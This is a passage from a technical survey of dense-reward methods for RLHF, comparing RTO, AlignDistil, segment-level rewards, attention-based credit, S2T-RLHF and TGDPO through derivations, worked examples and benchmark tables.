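| RS-PPO | Every token, with a correction at the last | Explicit score only | 27.52 | 19.2 |

Comparing RTO with DDPO isolates the effect of reward density. Both methods use the same models, sample fresh responses and give each response the same total reward. They differ only in when they give it. DDPO, which delays the whole reward to the last token, scored 5.9 points lower than RTO on one benchmark and 7.2 points lower on the other. Giving rewards at the end of each sentence produced scores in between.

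RS-PPO tests whether the DPO model's total reward for a response contributes to the result. It keeps the per-token DPO rewards but subtracts their sum at the last token, so the response's total reward is just the explicit reward model's score. This is reward shaping in the strict sense, because the optimal policy is the same as if the explicit score alone were given at the end. RS-PPO did about as well as RTO, so the DPO model's total reward added almost nothing, and its value lay in spreading the reward over the tokens, as Zhong and colleagues also conclude.

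Shaping does not change the optimum, so this is evidence that denser rewards make optimisation easier. The training curves support this, since the variants with denser rewards also reached higher scores on the explicit reward model. Better optimisation also produced answers that the judge preferred on new prompts, which is generalisation in the second of the three senses. None of these experiments measured transfer to other kinds of task.

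The obvious control for RS-PPO would be ordinary PPO with the same 1-billion-parameter reward model and critic, but the PPO baseline used larger ones. The researchers kept $\lambda$ at 0.95, so DDPO's weakness might partly reflect how little of a final reward reaches early tokens at that setting. A value of 1 would pass the reward back undiminished but add more noise. The researchers also report one figure per variant, without the variation between runs.

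A smaller experiment on Reddit summaries, with Pythia-2.8B as the policy and the DPO model as the only source of reward, gave a similar result. GPT-4 judged RTO's summaries better than the delayed version's in 67% of comparisons, PPO's in 67% and DPO's in 61%. With 100 comparisons for each pair, the standard error is about 5 points. The delayed version only tied with DPO, so in this test PPO with fresh responses showed no gain over DPO until the reward was dense.

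### A dense reward from the weaker kind of scorer

RTO's token rewards add up to an implicit reward, and implicit rewards tend to rank responses less accurately than explicit ones when the wording is new. PPO keeps producing new wording, so RTO applies its DPO model to text where that model is less reliable.

RS-PPO is one way to avoid this problem, because the explicit model determines which response gets the higher reward and the DPO model only affects which tokens receive credit early. If the DPO model scores a good paraphrase too low overall, the correction at the last token cancels the error. Bad token rewards can still slow or mislead training while the critic is inaccurate, but they do not change the optimal policy.

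Ordinary RTO has no such protection. Its DPO model was trained with $\beta=0.1$ and enters the reward with $\beta_1=0.05$, so the total includes half of the model's implicit reward and the full explicit score. RTO and RS-PPO performed alike, which suggests that this did little harm on prompts similar to the training data. These benchmarks do not test whether it would do more harm under a larger distribution shift, such as new domains or languages.

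A scorer could also be poor at ranking responses but good at locating faults within one. Ranking accuracy depends on the total score, in which many small errors accumulate, while credit assignment depends on differences between neighbouring tokens. The salary example fits this idea, but testing it would require many responses in which people had marked the faulty words.

### AlignDistil

RTO takes a single number from the DPO model at each position, for the token that the policy sampled. But the DPO model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so it could supply a full target distribution instead. Training one model (the student) to match the distributions of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

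Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, derived such a target from the RLHF objective. They replaced the explicit reward with the implicit reward of a DPO model trained with coefficient $\beta_0$, and gathered the terms for each token. The target is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y_t\mid s_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)^{\beta_0/\beta},$$

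and training minimises the KL divergence between policy and target at every position. If $\beta_0=\beta$, the target is the DPO model itself. A larger ratio goes beyond it, just as RTO's coefficients do.

The paper presents distillation towards this target as equivalent to RLHF with a DPO reward. In general, the equivalence is exact only when $\beta_0=\beta$. Otherwise each target needs a normalising constant that depends on the text so far, and the policy's earlier choices affect which constants apply. Suppose $\beta_0=2\beta$, and the reference and DPO models both begin with A or B at 50% each. After B, the two models agree. After A, the reference model gives two endings 50% each, while the DPO model gives them 90% and 10%. The RLHF optimum then chooses A 62% of the time, because there is more reward to gain after it. The target for the first token stays at 50%, because it doesn't depend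 on what follows.

The practical method changes the target in two ways. First, it brings in a second DPO model, trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and measures the reward as the log-ratio between the two. Second, it varies the strength of the push from token to token:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y_t\mid s_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)^{\alpha_t}.$$

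Here $\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}$ is the reversed model, trained with swapped labels, and $\alpha_t$ grows with the disagreement between the two models at that position. For example, if the DPO model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the reversed model gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, and $\alpha_t$ is 1, the target probabilities are about 79%, 20% and 1.6%. Where the two models agree, the target is the DPO model's distribution.

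Zhang and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on UltraFeedback, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. Their baselines included PPO, RTO and a second DPO run with $\beta=0.01$. The on-policy version of AlignDistil trains on the policy's own responses, and the off-policy version trains on the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (AE) and style-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard (AH), in per cent.

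| Method | Qwen2, AE | Qwen2, AH | Qwen2.5, AE | Qwen2.5, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.10 | 2.8 | 12.57 | 12.7 |
| DPO | 6.42 | 3.6 | 14.35 | 14.8 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 10.72 | 6.8 | 14.09 | 15.5 |
| PPO | 4.86 | 3.0 | 18.06 | 13.7 |
| RTO | 8.92 | 5.9 | 16.54 | 16.6 |
| AlignDistil, off-policy | 11.79 | 6.0 | 21.16 | 21.8 |
| AlignDistil, on-policy | 12.93 | 6.7 | 19.45 | 23.0 |

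These results are also an outside test of RTO, and they are less favourable to it. RTO clearly beat PPO on Qwen2 but fell behind it on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen2.5. On Qwen2, plain DPO with a weaker KL penalty beat RTO on both benchmarks, which suggests that some of RTO's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from moving further from the reference model. On Qwen2.5, weakening the penalty made little difference, and RTO stayed ahead of DPO.

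AlignDistil did best in three of the four columns and almost tied in the fourth. The off-policy version performed about as well as the on-policy one, so here a dense signal worked without fresh responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DPO models may score the policy's own text less reliably than the dataset's, which would offset the benefit of sampling. That explanation fits the general weakness of implicit rewards.

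The swapped-label model seems to help. On AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen2.5, on-policy AlignDistil scored 19.45% with the contrastive DPO reward and 16.51% with an ordinary one, which is about the same as RTO. On 1,000 test pairs, the contrastive reward ranked 71.3% correctly, an explicit reward model 71.2% and the ordinary DPO reward 69.5%. These differences in accuracy are small for a sample of that size.

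To measure the effect of density alone, the researchers trained on 10,000 prompts with the same contrastive reward and KL penalty in three forms: one score per response, one number per sampled token, and a full distribution per token. The per-response version was by far the slowest to learn, and the full distribution learned more than twice as fast as the single numbers. But the curves plot the learned reward itself, so they are evidence of faster learning but don't measure the quality of the answers.

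Another test makes the benchmark scores seem less reliable. When a constant $\alpha$ of 2.0 replaced the adaptive one, the length-controlled win rate of off-policy AlignDistil on Qwen2.5 rose from 21.16% to 25.17%, while average response length grew from 2,424 to 4,434. Zhang and colleagues treat this as over-optimisation and prefer the adaptive version, although it scores lower. Evidently, a policy that had drifted a long way could still score higher on the benchmark despite the correction for length.

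### What a teacher with the same data can add

A teacher model clearly adds something when it is larger than its student or has seen more data. But in RTO and AlignDistil, the DPO model and the final policy share a starting model and a dataset. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, ask what distillation adds in this case. They work mainly on competition mathematics, where the feedback is a right-or-wrong label for each answer instead of a preference pair.

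Their method has two stages. The starting model first writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. A teacher then trains on this fixed batch for dozens of steps, where four or so would be usual, with little to hold it near the starting model. The most effective loss treats the teacher's implicit reward $R(y)=\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y))$ as a predictor of whether an answer is correct:

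$$\mathcal{L}=-\,l\log\sigma(R(y))-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(R(y))\big),$$

with $l=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a relative of the DPO loss that needs no pairs. In the second stage, a student starts afresh from the starting model and trains on the same answers for 10 to 32 steps. The advantage of each token is its log-ratio between teacher and starting model, and clipping in the style of PPO keeps the student's steps small.

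Qwen3-4B averaged 68.5% over five contests at the start, the teacher 72.9% and the student 73.3%. For Nanbeige4-3B, another small reasoning model, the figures were 72.5%, 76.7% and 77.7%. Most of the improvement came from the teacher's training, and distillation added one percentage point or less.

Distillation did achieve about the same score with about half the drift. On three contests, a Qwen student scored 73.6% after two rounds of the method, each with a new batch of problems, at a KL divergence of 0.026 from the starting model. Two rounds of teacher training without distillation gave 74.0% at 0.054. A third round raised the student's score to 76.4%, but Chen and colleagues report no third round without distillation for comparison.

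On one contest, a Qwen student clearly beat its teacher, 65.1% to 61.0%, when the teacher's training was tightly constrained ($\beta=0.01$). With a looser constraint ($\beta=0.001$), the student scored 67.1% and the teacher 67.6%. This pattern did not hold for a Nanbeige student, which beat a teacher trained with a different, loosely constrained loss by 73.3% to 70.2% on the same contest. The researchers also used this contest to select their models, so these figures may be somewhat high.

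A student can overtake its teacher because the log-ratio between the teacher and the starting model stays fixed, so it keeps pushing the student in the same direction after the student has caught up. When Chen and colleagues replaced the starting model in the ratio with the current student, the signal faded as the two models converged, and the student stopped at 61.2%. RTO with an exponent of 5 and AlignDistil with a positive $\alpha_t$ also set targets beyond their teachers. The student may therefore beat its teacher by going further in the teacher's direction rather than through finer credit assignment. Training the teacher with a smaller $\beta$ would test this with little compute.

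The teacher does not have to perform well. In another version, the researchers trained a teacher so hard that its average on the five contests fell from 68.5% to 36.4%. They then used the log-ratio between this teacher and an earlier checkpoint from the same run, taken when training had mainly suppressed the model's answers. A student trained on that signal reached 71.1%. The token-by-token difference between the two checkpoints mattered, not the quality of either. But the method was sensitive to the learning rate used to make the earlier checkpoint. On a coding benchmark where Qwen3.5-9B started at 56.1%, the student scored 63.7% with one rate and 40.2% with another.

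None of these experiments kept the teacher's total reward fixed and gave it all at the end, as DDPO did, so they do not isolate the effect of dense rewards. They also do not check directly whether the tokens with large log-ratios are the ones that determine success. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) describes work by Armandpour and colleagues that estimates a token's value by sampling many continuations after it, which takes a lot of compute. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* instead approximates how each token's distillation update affects the reward, and weights the token accordingly.

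## Rewards for text segments instead of single tokens

RTO and AlignDistil give every token its own reward, although a token is often only a fragment of a word. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, give "Brit", "neo" and "redd" as examples from the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. Whether "neo" improves an answer depends on what follows it, but a standard reward model processes text from left to right and scores the fragment before it reaches the rest of the word. Yin, Yang and colleagues instead score short segments of text, usually about a phrase long, so a response still receives many rewards.

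### Cutting the text and scoring the pieces

The cuts depend on how predictable each token is. Before token $i$, the fine-tuned starting model gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a probability, and the entropy of that distribution is

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Entropy is close to zero when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are plausible. A new segment starts wherever the entropy $H_i$ exceeds 1.75 (2.0 for Llama-3-8B). With natural logarithms, 1.75 is the entropy of an even choice among about six tokens. This assumes that tokens are easy to predict inside a phrase but not at its start. A threshold of 0 makes every token a separate segment, and a threshold of 1,000 makes the whole response one segment.

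The reward model learns from labels on whole responses. Its score for a response is the average of its segment scores, and this average goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$e(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(e(x,y_w)-e(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ segments and $s_t$ is the prompt with all the text before that segment. Yin and colleagues chose the average after seeing that the preferred responses in their data contained more of the phrases that answered the question. They note that other datasets may need a different rule. As with DPO's token rewards, the labels constrain only the combined score. The model can learn to divide that score usefully among segments only from patterns across many pairs, such as the same kind of phrase recurring in preferred responses.

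PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, not their average. If a typical segment had a positive score, the policy could increase the sum by writing more segments, so the rewards need to be centred on zero. PPO implementations usually do this by subtracting the mean of many whole-response scores and dividing by their standard deviation. But opening segments are often greetings, which tend to score low, so subtracting the same mean from every segment would penalise greetings and produce what the researchers call an "impolite LM".

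They therefore let the mean and standard deviation depend on the segment's location in the response, $p=t/T$:

$$\mathrm{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma.$$

The method fits the four coefficients by regression on 60,000 items from the preference data. It normalises each segment's reward with the values for the segment's location, divides the normalised reward equally among the segment's tokens, and passes these token rewards to ordinary PPO.

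### One response, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "What do bees make honey from?" and the response is "Good question! They use nectar from flowers." All the numbers here are invented. The tokenizer splits the response into ten tokens with these entropies:

| Good | question | ! | They | use | nect | ar | from | flowers | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

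Three of the entropies exceed 1.75, so there are three segments: "Good question!", "They use nectar" and "from flowers." Real segments are longer, averaging 10 to 22 tokens at thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25.

The reward model scores the segments −0.4, 1.2 and 0.7, which average 0.5. If this response is the preferred one in its pair and the rejected response's segments average −0.3, the predicted probability of the correct label is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 0.69, and the loss is 0.37.

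Now suppose that the policy writes the same response during PPO. Let the regression give $\mathrm{Mean}(p)=0.8\log p+0.6$ and a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere.

| Segment | Tokens | Score | Mean at this location | Normalised reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good question! | 3 | −0.4 | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| They use nectar | 4 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 1.85 | 0.46 |
| from flowers. | 3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

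The greeting has the lowest score, but it is only slightly worse than other openings, so the policy receives only a small penalty for it. With a single mean of 0.2 for all locations, the greeting's normalised reward would have been −1.2. The two halves of "nectar" each get 0.46, so the reward no longer depends on how the tokenizer splits the word.

### Results for units of different sizes

Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each unit size on about 700,000 preference pairs, then ran PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Their token-level rewards come from an explicit reward model trained to score tokens, whereas RTO's come from a DPO model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (AE) and raw win rates on Arena-Hard (AH), in per cent.

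| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini, AE | Phi3-mini, AH | Phi3.1-mini, AE | Phi3.1-mini, AH | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89 | 25.1 | 14.93 | 14.5 | 16.31 | 10.4 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 19.39 | 19.5 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 22.48 | 23.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 26.19 | 28.5 | 25.11 | 30.4 |

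Segment rewards did best in all six columns, by 1.2 to 5.3 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and the 1.3-point lead over token rewards on Llama-3-8B could be due to chance. The same ranking on three models is better evidence than any single gap. The Llama policies scored almost the same on MT-Bench, with 7.11 for whole-response rewards, 7.13 for token rewards and 7.15 for segment rewards.

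Token rewards gave less consistent results. On Phi3-mini, they were barely ahead of the whole-response reward on AlpacaEval 2 and four points behind on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, and the token-level policy wrote shorter answers there (533 tokens on average, against 623), which may explain part of the deficit. On the other two models, token rewards beat the whole-response reward on both benchmarks. Phi3-mini had already been trained with DPO, while the other two had only had supervised fine-tuning. This might explain the different results, but the models differ in other ways too.

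The sentence-level condition cuts the text at commas, colons and semicolons as well as at full stops, so many of its segments are clauses and may be no longer than the entropy-based segments. If so, its lower AlpacaEval 2 score is due more to where the cuts fall than to segment length. Its policy also produced the longest answers, and correcting for length lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by more than seven points from the raw 32.92%.

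### Swapping the reward models

Changing the unit changes both the reward model and the places where rewards fall. Two crossed conditions on Phi3-mini help to separate these effects.

| Reward model trained on | PPO receives rewards for | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | The whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 |
| Segments | The whole response | 27.15 | 30.9 |
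| Segments | Each segment | 31.05 | 34.0 |
| Whole responses | Each segment | 14.39 | 11.1 |

When PPO received only the segment model's average score, at the end of the response, the policy did no better than with an ordinary reward model. The segment model's benefit therefore came from rewarding each segment, which added 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. RTO similarly beat its delayed-reward version, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the total reward also changes, from an average to a sum of normalised scores. These objectives have different optimal policies, so the gain could come from the change of objective as well as from easier learning.

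In the last row, using an ordinary reward model to score segments left the policy worse than before PPO, and its answers on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 1,473 characters to 691. An ordinary reward model's outputs before the last token are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured this with seven base models. Ordinary reward models picked the better of two complete responses 84–94% of the time, but only 48–60% of the time when given the first half of each, where guessing gives 50%. The first halves did contain useful evidence, because when Nikulkov added loss penalties that train every intermediate output to predict the final score, the largest model reached 88.9% on half-responses without becoming less accurate on complete ones.

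*RED* (2024) takes intermediate scores from an ordinary reward model without retraining it, and rewards each token by how much it changes the score. Over a whole response, these rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, so errors in the intermediate scores cancel. In the collapsed condition, PPO added up the intermediate scores themselves, so their errors became part of the objective. Noisy intermediate scores should therefore harm training less in *RED*, though they can still mislead the policy about individual tokens.

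### How much depends on normalisation

Yin and colleagues also trained Phi3-mini with simpler ways of normalising the segment rewards.

| Normalisation | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 | 29.9 | 2,446 |
| One mean and spread for all segments | 17.34 | 31.3 | 2,420 |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 20.30 | 29.2 | 2,551 |
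| By location | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the choice of normalisation changed the score by 11 to 14 points, while moving from whole-response to segment rewards changed it by four. With any of the simpler normalisation methods, segment rewards would have looked clearly worse than a whole-response reward. A fair comparison between reward units therefore depends on normalising each one well, and poor results for dense rewards elsewhere may be due to how the rewards were scaled rather than how dense they were.

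How a segment's reward is divided among its tokens also affects the results. Putting the whole reward on one token gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.98% on AlpacaEval 2, five points lower than equal division. On Arena-Hard it gave 39.1%, five points higher than equal division, with answers about 14% longer. Both methods give a response the same total reward, so in theory they have the same best policy. Which one looks better depends on whether the benchmark corrects for length. Repeating the full segment reward on every token changes the objective, because it multiplies each segment's reward by its length. The policy trained this way wrote short answers and scored 26.34% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.0% on Arena-Hard.

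Splitting the text into smaller segments, with a threshold of 1.5, also produced a weaker policy than thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25. In two sample responses, the token-level reward model gave high scores to isolated parts of words and to repeated sentences, while the segment-level model gave the repetitions low scores. These examples are consistent with the argument for larger units, but two responses are too few to establish it.

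### Tasks outside chat

Yin and colleagues ran the Phi3-mini policies on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. This checks whether the training transfers to other kinds of task. The table gives scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and sentences with an ambiguous reference (Winograd), and the average over all six tests.

| Unit of reward | GSM8K | ARC | Winograd | Average of six |
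|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 81.6 | 64.76 | 74.51 | 70.79 |
| Whole response | 77.8 | 64.76 | 74.35 | 70.29 |
| Sentence | 84.1 | 63.40 | 72.93 | 70.70 |
| Token | 87.3 | 62.71 | 71.43 | 70.90 |
| Segment | 86.7 | 62.71 | 72.06 | 70.98 |

The average scores hardly change, but the mathematics scores differ widely. The whole-response reward lowered the GSM8K score by almost four points, while token and segment rewards raised it by more than five. The crossed condition, which used the segment model for a single final score, fits this pattern with a result of 78.6. Dense rewards thus seem to have helped a skill that the chat benchmarks do not measure. Segment rewards had no advantage over token rewards here, and both lost about two points on ARC and two to three on Winograd.

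GSM8K is the only one of the six tests in which the model writes out a solution. In the others, it chooses among given options, so a change in how it writes has less effect. The mathematics result comes from one base model, and Yin and colleagues say they have yet to test the method properly on mathematics and code.

### Spreading a score by attention

Training a new reward model is not the only way to reward parts of a response. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score of an existing one. When a reward model computes its score at the last token, its attention layers assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each contributes to the computation. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales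 them to add up to 1 over the response. Each token then gets

$$r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,y),\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1.$$

In the three-token example from the start, the chosen response scored 0.8. With attention weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, its tokens would get rewards of 0.40, 0.08 and 0.32. The second token's reward would be positive, whereas the DPO model gave it −0.2. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the response's score, and ABC cannot penalise a mistake inside a good answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

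They also prove that ABC leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because each response's total reward is still its score. But ABC can still affect how PPO learns that policy, because PPO assumes that a token cannot affect the rewards of earlier ones. Under ABC it can, since every token's share depends on the final score. Suppose a 100-token answer scores 1, spread evenly, and a wrong last word would reduce the score to 0. PPO would attribute only 0.01 of that drop to the last word. Segment rewards largely avoid this problem, because the segment-level reward model scores each segment using only the text up to that point.

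The experiments compared ABC with ordinary RLHF and with spreading the score evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average learned reward during training.

| Task and policy | ABC | Ordinary RLHF | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

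On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered. The even spread also helped when the researchers forced the film reviews to be long. Ordinary RLHF runs often failed on these longer reviews, while runs with any of the dense rewards stayed stable. The ordinary runs that succeeded generally performed as well as those on shorter reviews. Much of the benefit on long text therefore came from more reliable training, which does not require precise credit assignment.

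An average over training reflects both how fast a policy learns and how good it ends up, and the learned reward does not measure quality. The best evidence on quality is that AlpacaEval's judge preferred the ABC dialogue policy to the ordinary one in 69.3% of comparisons. That test left out the policy trained with evenly spread rewards, so we can't tell from it how much the attention weights contributed.

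A later test suggests that attention does not locate mistakes well. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in solutions to maths problems. According to Nikulkov, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 24.7 with ABC, 43.2 with a DPO-style implicit reward and 44.9 with the method that trains every intermediate output. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. On Nikulkov's chat data, implicit rewards ranked complete responses 6 to 11 points less accurately than ordinary reward models, but they were right on 74–80% of half-responses. This supports the possibility raised by RTO that a scorer can rank whole responses poorly but still help assign credit within them.

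### S2T-RLHF

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that dividing a noisy score very finely amplifies the noise. Their method keeps the existing reward model and divides its score in two stages, among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence:

1. Delete one word from a sentence, score the altered response again, and record how the score and the sentence's numerical representation changed. Repeat this up to three times per sentence.
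2. Fit an influence vector to each sentence, which describes how changes in its meaning affect the score.
3. Turn the influence vectors into shares of the score with a rule based on Nash bargaining, a way of dividing a joint gain that avoids leaving any party with almost nothing.
4. Let a small network, trained along with the policy, divide each sentence's share among its tokens.

If two sentences influence the score in unrelated ways, the bargaining rule gives them shares in proportion to the lengths of their vectors, so lengths of 3 and 1 give 75% and 25%. A vector's length does not show whether the sentence raised or lowered the score, so in this case a sentence that lowered it could get the larger share.

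The shares do not become separate rewards in PPO. They rescale the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t=A\,\big[(1-m)+m\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big].$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share and $m$ sets how strongly the shares count. Clipping stops any one token from dominating. Like ABC, the method pushes all the tokens in a response in the same direction, but by different amounts.

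The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, larger than the one used in training but from the same family, scored S2T-RLHF's responses higher than ordinary RLHF's in 51.1% of comparisons and lower in 39.5%. Against ABC, a simpler dense reward, the figures were 48.7% and 43.8%. The policies then answered prompts from four safety and toxicity datasets not used in training. S2T-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF on all four, though by as little as 3 points on two of them, and lost to ABC on both toxicity datasets.

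The evidence on stability is also mixed. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective fluctuated about a tenth as much from step to step as with ordinary RLHF. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, it fluctuated only about a third less. In one run at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ABC's training reward fell below zero, while S2T-RLHF's did not. Chan and colleagues had trained other models with ABC at a slightly higher learning rate and found it more stable than ordinary RLHF, so token-level credit does not always lead to this collapse.

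Much of the method's benefit remains when all sentences get equal shares instead of shares set by bargaining. With equal shares, the policy won 51.4% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 38.8%, compared with 53.3% and 38.3% for the full method. The full method takes 81.5% more time per training step than ordinary RLHF, mostly to score the altered responses, whereas ABC takes 13.5% more.

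## TGDPO, which puts token rewards inside the DPO loss

PPO accepts any reward, so RTO and the segment-level methods could replace one final score with many smaller ones. DPO's loss contains only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses, so it has no term for an outside reward. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings in token rewards from another model by multiplying each token's log-ratio by a weight that depends on that token's reward. It trains on a fixed dataset, so it tests whether dense rewards help without PPO, a critic or fresh samples.

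The weights are easy to add to the code but harder to justify. In ordinary DPO, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. If each token is a separate decision, every partial text $s_t$ has its own partition function $Z(s_t)$, and two responses share partial texts only until their first different token. In the argument behind RTO, terms of this kind cancel by telescoping, but only if every token has the same coefficient.

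### From token rewards to a loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective with a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$ at every token:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\Big(r(s_t,y_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\right].$$

It then takes four steps:

1. Split the objective into one problem per token. The best total for a single policy is at most the sum of the best results for the separate tokens, because each token's problem can choose its own policy.
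2. In each problem, replace the partial texts written by the policy with texts from a fixed distribution. Without this change, the problem has no simple solution.
3. Divide by $\beta$, then replace $\beta$ with $\beta f(\hat r_t)$. Here $\hat r_t$ is the token's reward according to an existing model, and $f$ is a function that is always positive.
4. Solve for the true reward, add it up over the tokens, and put the totals for the two responses into the Bradley-Terry formula.

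After the third step, the optimal policy for each token is again a tilted version of the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\frac{1}{Z(s_t)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s_t,y_t)}{\beta f(\hat r_t)}\Big).$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,y_t)=\beta f(\hat r_t)\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\beta f(\hat r_t)\log Z(s_t).$$

The first two steps can change which policy is best. Suppose a response can open with A, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to no further reward, or with B, which earns nothing but leads to a second token that earns 2. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best total is 2. Maximising the first token's reward alone means opening with A, and maximising the second's alone means opening with B, so the upper bound is 1 + 2 = 3. Once the partial texts are fixed, only the first token's reward affects the choice of opening,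 so the resulting policy opens with A and earns 1.

This does no harm if each token's reward already includes its effect on later rewards, as an ideal DPO log-ratio does. A would then score −1 and B would score 0. Comparisons of whole responses give the same results with these rewards as with the original ones, so the derivation could have been based on them, but it does not include this condition.

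Writing $\ell_t=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big)$ for the log-ratio of the policy under training, the final loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TGDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}\beta f_w(\hat r_t)\,\ell_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}\beta f_l(\hat r_t)\,\ell_t\Big).$$

If every weight is 1, this is the DPO loss. In practice, Zhu and colleagues first train an ordinary DPO model and use its token rewards as $\hat r_t$. The weights are

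$$f_w(\hat r_t)=1+\alpha\hat r_t,\qquad f_l(\hat r_t)=1-\alpha\hat r_t,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the token rewards count. Tokens that the DPO model favours get more weight in the chosen response and less in the rejected one.

### The weights on one pair

The table applies these formulas to the three-token responses from the start, with $\alpha=0.5$. The margin comparison assumes that the new policy has the same log-ratios as the DPO model and that both use $\beta=0.5$.

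| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, DPO reward | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chosen, weight | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | – |
| Chosen, weighted reward | 0.78 | −0.18 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| Rejected, DPO reward | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Rejected, weight | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.2 | – |
| Rejected, weighted reward | −0.63 | 0.26 | −0.48 | −0.85 |

The margin is 1.93, where DPO gave 1.4, and the predicted probability of the label rises from 80% to 87%.

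The DPO model gives the second token of the chosen response a negative reward, which marks it as a poor token in a good answer. Its weight of 0.9 multiplies an upward push, so training still raises the token's probability, at 90% of the strength that DPO would use. The gradient therefore does not support Zhu and colleagues' claim that a weight below 1 makes training progressively lower the probability of such a token. The second token of the rejected response has a positive reward, but training still lowers its probability, at 85% of the usual strength. Updates to other tokens could move either probability the other way, since all tokens share one network, but the token's own term in the loss would not.

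Only a negative weight could reverse the push, and the derivation requires $f$ to be positive. *GAW-PO* (2026), a later method that weights the tokens of rejected responses between 0 and 1, correctly describes tokens with small weights as getting a weaker penalty.

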